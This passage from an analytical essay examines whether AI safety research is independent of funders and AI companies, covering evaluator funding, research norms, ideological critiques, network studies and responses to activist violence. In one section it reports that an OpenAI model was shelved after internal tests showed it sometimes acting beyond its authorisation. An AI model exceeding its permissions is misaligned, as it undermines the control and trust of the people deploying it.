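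A researcher who wants to avoid Epoch's mistake should make sure before signing that the contract lets them name the funder from the start, publish unfavourable results and tell readers what the funder could see.

### What evaluators accept from companies

Groups that test models for danger have a difficult relationship with AI companies because they need cooperation from the companies whose products they judge. METR has responded by refusing payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits, which it discloses.

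Refusing fees removes an obvious reason to please the company. Outsiders can partly check METR's accounts, and a firm that depends on evaluation fees couldn't adopt the same rule without finding other income. But the company can still refuse access next time, and readers who know only that METR took no fee would overestimate its freedom. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report because METR had seen confidential information.

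A complete rule would therefore also cover who can delay or edit a report and whether the evaluator may say that a company refused access. Legislators could go further and give evaluators a right of access, so that access wouldn't depend on staying on good terms with the companies.

People can also be reluctant to offend companies that don't pay them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied in The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Financial accounts would not reveal that kind of dependence, but outsiders can look at what an organisation recommends, and especially at whether it has ever recommended something its partners opposed.

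### A code for safety claims

Rules about money show who might influence a result, but not whether the result is right. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct for the research itself, known as ECAISA. Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that the standards of ordinary AI research don't suit safety research. A researcher who builds a better translation system has to show what it can do on average, while a safety researcher has to show what a system won't do, even in rare cases and when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A model that passes 99.9% of tests may still be unsafe because of the 0.1% it fails.

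Navaie argues that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the better the evidence for a safety claim should be. He draws a comparison with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't propose that number for AI, because nobody has the data to calculate it.

The code has eight principles, including independent verification and a careful account of what remains uncertain. Assessors score each paper on a three-level scale. Four levels of disclosure let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details without hiding everything, and seven mechanisms are meant to stop people from gaming the scores. A good score would mean that outsiders could inspect the evidence and challenge it, but it wouldn't certify that a system is safe.

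To see how far current work falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers.

| What he looked for | Papers that had it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0–28% |
| A substantive statement of remaining risks or limits | 90% | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

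The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to show independence. None of the ten papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. He is probably right, but the test is harsh, because other groups usually publish replications after the original paper has appeared. He also judged all ten papers himself. A larger study with a second assessor and at least 30 papers is under way, and he registered its methods in advance so that readers can see whether he changed them.

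Nearly every paper admitted to weaknesses, so the admission does little to distinguish one paper from another. In a separate trial of the scoring system on eight papers, almost none gave a structured list of uncertainties or put numbers on the remaining risk. Assessors in that trial agreed well, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that different people can apply the system in much the same way, but nobody yet knows whether papers that score well are more reliable.

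It is hard to get any laboratory to be the first to adopt independent verification. A laboratory that adopts the code alone spends more on each paper and exposes its weaknesses while its rivals look confident. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and looks to institutions to solve it. If a conference or funder required the same evidence from everyone, a laboratory could no longer drop the standard when a result disappointed it, although meeting a compulsory standard would be weaker evidence of the laboratory's character.

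### Peer-reviewed publication

Researchers can already have strangers review their work by submitting it to academic journals and conferences. Habryka says that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Anyone can read and comment on it there, but an academic who has never used the site may not find it or know which comments to trust.

Supporters of peer review say it forces authors to state their claims clearly and compare them with earlier work. Reviewers from outside the community may quickly notice that someone has already done the same work, or that an argument is incomplete. Academics have complained that people on the forums rediscover ideas from other fields without realising it. Some critics add that staying out of academic journals protects forum writers from competition, because newcomers have to learn the community's vocabulary and seek out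 its members before they can challenge them.

Opponents reply that the forum's pages are free to read and that the real obstacle is time. One full-time alignment researcher thought that preparing papers for machine-learning conferences could halve some people's useful output, or do more harm if it changed what they chose to study. A former neuroscientist got more analysis, and got it much sooner, from public comments on a forum post than from private review at a journal. Reformatting a post isn't always enough either, since moderators of a preprint server have rejected some hastily converted alignment posts.

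A sensible compromise is for researchers to develop ideas on a forum and send the most important ones to outside reviewers. A hype-driven group will find it harder to get a paper into a demanding conference than to win praise from its own readers, because people outside the group decide what is accepted. But peer review does more to address the concern that researchers are credulous than concerns about who funds them.

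### Who can afford to be independent

Most of these measures cost money, so they may favour organisations that are already rich. METR can refuse fees because donors support it, whereas a new evaluator may have to accept a company's payment or close. Officials who treat the lack of an audit as suspicious will then favour organisations that can afford one, mistaking their wealth for integrity.

Organisations with one donor also have trouble finding others. A commenter under Berger's post pointed out that charities in this field usually receive about what a project costs. Growing businesses may put 20% to 60% of their spending into sales and marketing, but these charities have nothing left over to look for new supporters. The commenter suggested that perhaps 20% to 40% of Open Philanthropy's money should go towards this kind of growth. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had instead discouraged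 him from building systems to help other donors give and had declined to fund that work. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

Funders could answer much of the objection by paying for checks as part of each grant and by requiring less of small projects. Navaie's code already uses tiers to vary its requirements. A small group can also list its donors, publish its contracts and record its predictions before an experiment at almost no cost. People can show independence without an institution by resigning and forfeiting pay, though few can afford to.

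### What a cautious funder leaves out

A funder worried about its reputation can also narrow what researchers study. Habryka called Good Ventures' policy a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions because it excluded people who shared the foundation's aim of making AI safe. He argued that the subject is too complicated to decide in advance which conclusions are acceptable, and that funders should judge people by their consistency and the accuracy of their predictions.

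Research on digital minds is an example of what a funder might lose by avoiding topics that sound strange. One commenter thought it could help prevent an AI takeover, because developers might get misaligned systems to reveal themselves by offering them something they want, and would need to know what that is. Another doubted that an AI would believe the offer, since developers could more easily trick it than deal with it honestly. This is an ordinary scientific disagreement, and it will remain unresolved if researchers avoid the question.

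People who work on animal welfare made a similar point from experience. One wrote that stunning shrimp before slaughter, which they considered one of the most cost-effective projects available, could attract funding only because effective altruists had once been willing to explore odd ideas. Research on wild animals had also seemed risky to the movement's image, but the commenter thought the field's main organisation now looked like any other scientific group. Another reader noted that most of the bad press in the year before Good Ventures dropped some subjects had concerned AI risk and FTX, not those subjects.

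Moskovitz can fairly answer that nobody has a right to his money. He wanted other donors to take over the work he stopped funding, and projects may do better with a donor who believes in them. That answer would be stronger if other donors of similar size existed. When one foundation supplies much of a field's money, its private dislikes shape the field's public conclusions, and outsiders may mistake those dislikes for findings. One commenter had met people who assumed they should divide their own giving the way Open Philanthropy divided its budget.

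A funder can reduce this danger by publishing a list of what it won't support and saying whether it doubts the work or worries about being associated with it. Researchers would then know which questions to take to other funders, and other donors would know where their money was most needed. Good Ventures withheld its list, so the policy that distanced it from a suspect community also made its influence harder to examine.

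## The critics' case that the independence is not real

When Dustin Moskovitz's foundation stopped funding the rationalists, it kept funding AI safety. Some critics see the break as a dispute within one community, because the two sides still share so many people, donors and ideas. Other critics doubt that the field is independent of AI companies. They think researchers who warn about an all-powerful machine create good publicity for the companies building one, whether they mean to or not.

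The accusations of shared ideology and of advertising don't fit together easily, because people who share an ideology believe what they say about superintelligence and advertisers may not. A critic who makes both accusations has to explain which people each one applies to.

### Seven outlooks in one acronym

The best-known case for a shared ideology is a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres had spent ten years in the circles the paper describes, working largely on AI safety, and coined the acronym TESCREAL for them. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were optimistic transhumanists who wanted to extend life and intelligence without limit. Cosmists look forward to people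 merging with machines and spreading through space. Longtermists give someone who will live in the far future as much moral weight as someone alive today.

Gebru and Torres begin *The TESCREAL Bundle* with eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). The first eugenicists, followers of Francis Galton, hoped to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Their movement declined in the 1970s, but in the 1990s genetic engineering led a second wave to hope they could improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, links the two waves, and that the other six outlooks in the bundle are closely connected to it. They also see the first wave's prejudices in the communities around these outlooks. Their evidence includes offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray's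 writings on race and intelligence, and a preoccupation with IQ.

Gebru and Torres then argue that these outlooks drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. Believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres see both expectations as parts of one quasi-religious story, which people can use to justify both building AGI and worrying about it. In the paper's abstract, posted on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they accuse the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups.

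Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is enough to explain an oil company but explains only half of what AI companies do, or less. Two of DeepMind's three founders had a long history in the TESCREAL movement before they started the company, and Google bought it later in the hope of making money. Torres said that AI safety "emerged directly out of" the same movement, as the leading AI companies did. On this account, a safety researcher who keeps away from those companies is only keeping away from groups that share the field's origins.

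Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. These sources are good evidence of who knew whom and who provided the money. MIRI's history supports this part of the argument, since it began on transhumanist mailing lists and Peter Thiel was among the early donors. The sources are much weaker evidence of what a typical safety researcher believes today, and Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views.

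The acronym also groups together people who spend money against one another. Jaiswal's list of the movement's billionaires includes Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, who have funded AI safety, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies left free to build. Torres has answered that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but the two groups disagree about whether companies should face safety rules.

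Apart from their historical arguments, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can't test a system for safety unless they know what it is for, so a machine meant to do everything is unsafe by design. They prefer systems built for defined tasks, such as diagnosing a particular disease. Many safety researchers also worry that nobody can test a general system thoroughly, although they fear a different kind of failure.

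### What an idea's origin can tell us

The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, also introduced correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that algorithms discriminate, and nobody rejects their results because a eugenicist invented the methods.

The fear of losing control of machines also has more than one source, and it predates the words "extropian" and "longtermist" by decades. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance came "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable.

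Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) offer a more careful version of the reply in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They observe that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together" in one person or community, and that a field with objectionable origins can develop in a good direction. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction that people can agree on the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, someone can accept the concept of AI safety but reject the conception that gives AGI a special place in human history. Bristow and colleagues still want researchers to find out which parts of the field's work the suspect ideas have influenced.

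This reply is a better defense of the researchers' claims than of their independence. Suppose ten researchers say that AI systems may escape human control. Their agreement is impressive if each reached that view from different evidence, but if all ten read the same book in the same student society, a listener should count their views as little more than one. They may still be right, but listeners who can't judge the arguments themselves are relying on the researchers' agreement, so it matters a great deal how that agreement came about.

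### How the field makes new members

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, began studying AI safety in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was about to make a small, close-knit community much richer. Her group asked what the study would be worth if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew despite FTX's collapse.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field as a culture with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the culture takes shape: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group out of interest in the ethics of technology, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,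 chooses a career to reduce risks from AI, and takes a job building language models. She realises only then that the community that shaped her decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

Ahmed gave more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said newcomers to the community came mainly from a few subjects, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and read a small canon of books. They published on forums without peer review and built quickly on one another's posts. The community also had its own foundations, think tanks and polling organisations, which produced statistics about the public's fear of AI and passed them to the media and to officials. In her view, the community was using such institutions as others always had, not distorting how they normally work, and its success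 showed how fragile the institutions were.

A foundation that funds people who already share its concerns can make a field reflect its priorities, even if every researcher is sincere and nobody is bribed. Some professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and Ahmed says they treated it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. A defender of the field could use the same example to show that people can take a movement's money without joining the movement. The critics and the defender are both right, because the professors kept their own opinions but spent the semester on a subject the fund had chosen.

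Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe AI safety in depth rather than examine neighbouring communities closely, so their study shows how the field reproduces itself but not whether it is more closed than other young fields, which also have canons, mentors and favourite funders. When a LessWrong user posted the study's abstract and introduction, the post drew just three comments, which were about its formatting, its lack of a clear main point, and the user not having written it. One thread proves little, but this one doesn't suggest that the community welcomes outside criticism.

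### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how isolated AI safety research is. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified papers that used only safety terms as pure safety, those that used only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, dropped everyone with only one paper, and built a network linking any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had written together.

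The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figure for each camp. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, the two lower percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a camp.

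The calculation works only if there are just two kinds of author. But 51% of the people in the network were mixed, so it must either have left them out or assigned them to one side. The headline figure therefore shows that specialists who stay in one camp mostly write with each other, not that four out of five collaborations in the whole network stay within one camp.

Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with copies in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

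| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs from opposite camps who are linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They conclude from the upper rows that contact between the camps depends on a handful of brokers. But the brokers are nearly as important when the labels are random, so much of this pattern comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because it shows that safety and ethics researchers are about a fifth harder to connect than chance would predict.

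For the critics' purpose, the study's more basic limitation is that it measures distance from AI ethics, not ties to effective altruism, the rationalists or AI companies. It also leaves out forums and preprints, where the most insular work is likely to appear. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialities, whose researchers may write together just as rarely. The divide still matters, because people from another camp are the most likely to question an assumption that everyone in one's own camp shares.

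### What the field studies and how far it agrees

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) repeats the ideological charge and adds figures on the content of conference papers. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers accepted at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva and Oduro connect this neglect to the eugenic history that Gebru and Torres describe.

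The definitions produce some of this contrast. A language model put each paper into a single category, with instructions to treat discrimination as ethics, and misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as safety. A paper that studied racial bias as a safety problem would probably have ended up under ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who think AI safety includes all work to reduce harm from AI, would count many of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers as safety. But even on the narrow definition, strikingly few papers on protecting people from AI systems asked whether the protection works equally well for everyone.

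Defenders reply that the field contains too many conflicting opinions to be one ideology. Bristow and colleagues list questions on which people worried about AI disagree, such as whether intelligence can be measured, whether companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither the safety stereotype nor the ethics one. Safety researchers also disagree about whether anyone should be building advanced AI, which divides those who work for Anthropic from those who protest outside its offices.

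Roytburg and Miller found that half of the regular authors had used the vocabulary of both camps, which supports this reply. The support is weaker than it looks, because people who write more papers have more chances to use a term from each list. Among all authors, including those with one paper, only 18.3% had used both vocabularies.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which collected researchers' views of their own field, warns readers that everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. A sceptic would learn little from their disagreements about methods, just as disagreements among Catholics don't show that they lack a shared faith.

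The critics are right that the field has a common history and overlapping funders, and that its members learned many of the same assumptions from one another. But that doesn't make every separation cosmetic. A researcher who takes no money from the movement, publishes where strangers review the work and collaborates with people who doubt existential risk has cut ties that the critics themselves consider important. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people act as "surprising validators", who say so when the other side is right or their own is wrong. Doing this also signals independence, because someone whose job and friendships depend on one camp risks them by publicly siding with the other.

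### Warnings as advertising

Critics who call extinction warnings marketing point to who benefits from them. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction gives AI companies publicity, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. It also attracts investors, and recruits who want important work. It gives executives influence over regulation, since they can present themselves as the only people who understand the danger, and it may lead to burdensome rules that only large firms can afford. Meanwhile, officials pay less attention to copyright, surveillance and low pay. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, complained that the alarm let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate. News organisations also benefit, because frightening stories attract readers.

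*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers an explanation for why such claims last. Hype about a new gadget ends when the gadget disappoints, but "deep hype" concerns a transformation so distant and vague that nobody can check it now, so investors can keep believing in it for years. Fear also helps sustain it, because an investor who is supposedly protecting humanity's future can present an extreme gamble as a duty. The argument is theoretical and rests on selected statements by people in the industry. It applies better to loose talk about the destiny of civilisation than to warnings that give a date or describe a test, since those warnings can be checked.

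Bristow and colleagues think well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote corporate interests when they discuss existential risk. Non-profits have a related incentive that does not depend on AI companies, since a research group whose donors fear catastrophe would find it awkward to report that the danger is small.

But a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. Insurers benefit when people worry about floods, which are a real danger. The marketing theory also can't explain the earliest warnings, because Wiener had nothing to sell in 1960 and Yudkowsky was worried about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. Spreading fear is also risky for a company, since it may drive away customers and employees or lead governments to impose rules the company dislikes. Whether alarm helps a company overall probably depends on how much there is and who hears it.

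### What a publicist would avoid

If warnings are advertising, they should make the product sound powerful, not badly made, and recommend remedies that suit the company, such as more money for its own safety team. The evidence should always point towards greater capability, and the concern should fade when acting on it becomes expensive. Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe might do some of these things too, so the useful evidence is conduct that doesn't fit the pattern.

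It also matters whether the conduct is a company's or a researcher's. A company's decisions result from arguments among executives, lawyers, investors and researchers, so an outsider can't tell from them what any one employee believes. A researcher can be entirely sincere even if the employer's sales staff welcome the publicity. Four events from 2026 show how much an outsider can learn about companies and about individual researchers.

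### Coxon gives up his shares

Jacob Coxon attacked the leading AI companies when he left Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that he resigned before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares that were not yet his to keep. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later.

People who suspected "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale have trouble explaining Coxon's conduct. He named his own employer among the culprits and gave up a stake in the sale that the fear was supposedly meant to promote. Even someone who wanted only attention would have done better to wait until his shares vested and then resign with much the same post. The size of his sacrifice depends on how many shares he was due and how soon he would have owned them. He did gain a huge audience, which some people would value highly, but he used it to support a ban that would hurt Anthropic, and he was still doing so on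 the day the shares went on sale.

His resignation is therefore good evidence that he means what he says, which answers the accusation of salesmanship. It is not evidence that his forecast is correct or that he reached it independently, since people give up careers and fortunes for mistaken beliefs they learned from their friends. Gebru and Torres could accept every detail of his story and still accuse him of sharing the movement's ideology, because they think the movement is full of true believers.

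His departure also tells us little about the colleagues who stayed. Some may have kept their shares because they disagreed with him, and others because they thought they could do more good inside the company or had children to support. Outsiders who treat resignation as the only proof of sincerity will trust only people who no longer have access to the models.

### METR doubts its own figures

METR is best known for its "time horizons". It gives a model tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Journalists and forecasters like the measure because it shows AI progress as a single rising line.

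In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said its own figures for the model were not robust. It had earlier warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in March its correction of a modelling problem had lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. An organisation that depended on alarm would have had good reason to publish the most impressive figure without mentioning these doubts.

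Nearly every paper in Navaie's sample also listed weaknesses, but these usually leave the main result intact. METR had more to lose from its warning, which undermined the number readers most wanted, on the measure that made METR famous. The March correction is even better evidence, since anyone could compare the old and new figures and see that METR had lowered its estimates of what recent AI models can do.

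However, a careful warning can still alarm people. A reader who learns that a model has outgrown the test may conclude that it is more powerful than the test could show. METR also can't prevent others from repeating a doubtful figure without mentioning the doubt. Its conduct does show that it will weaken its own headline when the evidence is poor, which directly answers the charge of hype. That conduct shows less about METR's relations with AI companies. METR doesn't charge them for evaluations, but it needs their permission to test their models.

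### OpenAI holds back a model

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do.

A company that shelves a finished model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. The reason, that the model didn't follow instructions, was also unflattering. A company that wants to advertise danger would rather say that its model is too clever to release.

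But a firm with no interest in existential risk might have made the same decision. Businesses give these systems access to their files and accounts, and a system that exceeds its permissions is a defective product that could bring lawsuits. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether the firm sincerely fears losing control or is acting out of ordinary commercial caution.

OpenAI could also reverse the decision at any time. Outsiders would learn more from what it did next, especially if it published the tests and let an independent evaluator confirm the fix before the model's release. Until then, the episode shows only that OpenAI would forgo some revenue for a while when its own tests went badly. It is not evidence about the sincerity of OpenAI's safety researchers, who may have persuaded the executives or may have had less influence than the lawyers.

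### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The old pledge cost very little for years, although it had looked like a costly commitment. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a promise is worth $100 million a year to a company in public trust and easier recruitment, and that keeping it would one day cost $2 billion. A company that intends to keep the promise and one that doesn't would both make it and collect $100 million a year until that day. Outsiders couldn't tell the two apart before then, and if the company can cancel the promise first, they may never find out which kind it was.

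A sincere company could have reached the same decision. If Anthropic believes that AI is dangerous and that its rivals are less careful, it may think that pausing alone would let them take the lead. This argument is coherent, but it would be just as convenient for a company that cared only about market share. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competition when it made the promise, so anyone who trusted the company because of that promise has reason to trust its other voluntary promises less.

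In the same month, Anthropic was defying the Pentagon over the use of its models. It accepted a serious loss on one question while removing a possible future loss on another. An outsider who saw only one of these decisions would have judged the company much too kindly or too harshly.

The withdrawn pledge is evidence about Anthropic, but it would be unfair to hold it against every researcher there, since some may have opposed the change. The withdrawal put researchers who had publicly defended the company by citing the pledge in an awkward position. Outsiders can fairly ask them whether they still think the company deserves the trust they once asked for, and what it would have to do for them to decide it doesn't.

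## What disavowals did after threats and violence

Jacob Coxon's resignation showed that he was sincere, but that does not reassure people who fear that believing extinction is coming drives some people to violence.

AI safety groups and related communities have had to respond to killings linked to the Zizians, a reported threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025, and the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Condemning the violence was easy, and the responses differed much more in what people had done beforehand and how much checkable information they disclosed.

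### The Zizians

Brennan reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the loose group around the blogger Ziz LaSota is linked to six violent deaths. Brennan spoke to ten people connected with this and other troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community. Brennan is also a rationalist, and some of the ten were friends or former partners, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

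The group's connection to AI safety is indirect. Its members adopted the rationalists' belief in the historic importance of AI and their interest in decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. They concluded from an obscure version of that theory that they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan thinks the violence came more from this belief, which members had defended for years, than from manipulation by a leader. The victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, neither of whom had anything to do with building AI.

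Some rationalists had noticed the danger almost two years before the shooting in Vermont. Ziz and others had protested at a reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, and by February 2023 a long article about the group was circulating on LessWrong. One user there advised people not to follow Ziz's ideas because so many who tried had come to harm. The same user objected to calling her cartoonishly evil, because readers given that description might find her blog more reasonable than they expected and begin to trust it.

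Bans could do little about such a group. An organiser can keep someone out of a workshop but can't stop them from reading Ziz's blog, and Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the main witness against several members, seems to have had little other contact with her. Members also tended to cut themselves off from old friends, who might otherwise have noticed that something was wrong. Banning people who have already turned against a community is also a weak signal of its independence from them, since the community loses nothing by it.

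After the killings of early 2025, rationalists discussed the group publicly on LessWrong. The opening post of *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond* acknowledged that the people accused had taken part in rationalist circles. It asked anyone with information to share it, under a pseudonym if they were afraid, and linked to a local newspaper's investigation, two timelines and a folder of documents. An acquaintance of the German member who died in Vermont remembered a nonviolent nerd, and asked how to notice if the same thing was happening to a friend. Another participant, who had doubted in an interview that the incidents formed one conspiracy, now accepted that denying any connection "would be kinda dumb".

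The thread was better evidence of good faith than a press release, because people admitted to friendships and mistakes they could have kept quiet about. It was less suited to reassuring strangers, since a journalist who opened it would have found a long argument about Ziz's theory that the two halves of the brain hold separate people. Most participants rejected the theory, and some carefully explained how the optic nerve works to support their objections.

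Outsiders have distinguished the community from the killers while still acknowledging the connection. Abrams notes in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that LaSota doesn't represent rationalists as a whole, but still presents the Zizians as a forerunner of the attack on Altman's home. She writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Brennan's explanation fits the choice of victims better than Abrams's does.

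### Stop AI warns about its co-founder

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, whose US leaders wouldn't let them break the law at protests. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI as extremely hostile to the rest of the AI safety field, so anyone who blames safety researchers for Stop AI's conduct is blaming people the group regards as opponents.

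In November 2025 the group published a statement saying that Kirchner had made remarks renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. The group kept him away from the money, expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. He accepted responsibility, and the others didn't think he posed an immediate threat. On the morning of 21 November they found his home unlocked and empty, and then alerted security staff at the major AI companies and named him publicly.

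WIRED reported that OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside that afternoon and to remove their badges when they left. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner has not given his side and was still missing in April 2026.

Stop AI's warnings to the police and the companies are some of the best evidence of nonviolence from any of these groups. A group that secretly approved of attacks would not tell the possible victims whom to look out for. Stop AI would have been foolish to invent the warnings, because the police and the companies know whether they received them. The group also linked its own name to a frightening story. It may partly have wanted to avoid blame if Kirchner hurt someone, but whatever the motive, the warnings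 made the companies' staff safer.

The group then weakened its statement with the last few lines, which it addressed to Kirchner. It told him that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from". It ended with a slogan about winning and never pausing. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear him, and insisted that he had to stop working on AI in any capacity. Another reader supposed that the remark about crossing a line meant only that he hadn't yet carried out an attack. The slogan is hard to defend, but the kind words might have persuaded a desperate man to come home.

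PauseAI US had a different problem because outsiders could easily mistake it for Stop AI. It condemned violence and said the two organisations were separate, which any group in its position would have done. It also described its rules. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. At protests, organisers check the signs and reject some, such as those showing blood, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. Anyone who attends a protest can see whether these protest rules are followed.

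PauseAI US also disclosed that it had organised a protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI. Critics could use this admission against it, which makes its claim not to have worked with Stop AI since then more believable. The split is stronger evidence of independence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" over their plans to break the law. She did this long before anyone accused Kirchner of threatening violence, when losing two committed activists brought her no public credit.

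Outsiders gave Stop AI less credit for expelling Kirchner, which it had done only days before the lockdown. OpenAI's internal message described him as being from Stop AI, although he had posted hours earlier that he no longer belonged to it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, later told Goldman that the lockdown was one of the warning signs people had ignored, but she didn't credit the activists with raising the alarm.

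### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco, damaging a gate but hurting nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Investigators allege he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", discussed killing Altman and listed other AI executives.

He pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said that he was having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him excessively. The judge agreed to a mental health evaluation. There appears to have been no verdict by November 2026, so his motives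 are still only alleged.

Moreno-Gama had links to both protest groups through his posts on PauseAI's Discord chat server and Stop AI's public forum. His lawyer said that he "has been publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. If that is right, he knew the lawful side of the movement well.

### PauseAI's statement, line by line

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* opens by condemning the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and by wishing Altman's family well. PauseAI had to include this, but the words prove little by themselves.

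The suspect had joined the public Discord server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. Faking that number would be risky, because other users had been able to read and count the messages, and investigators could ask Discord for its records. That averages fewer than three messages every two months, which isn't much for a committed member.

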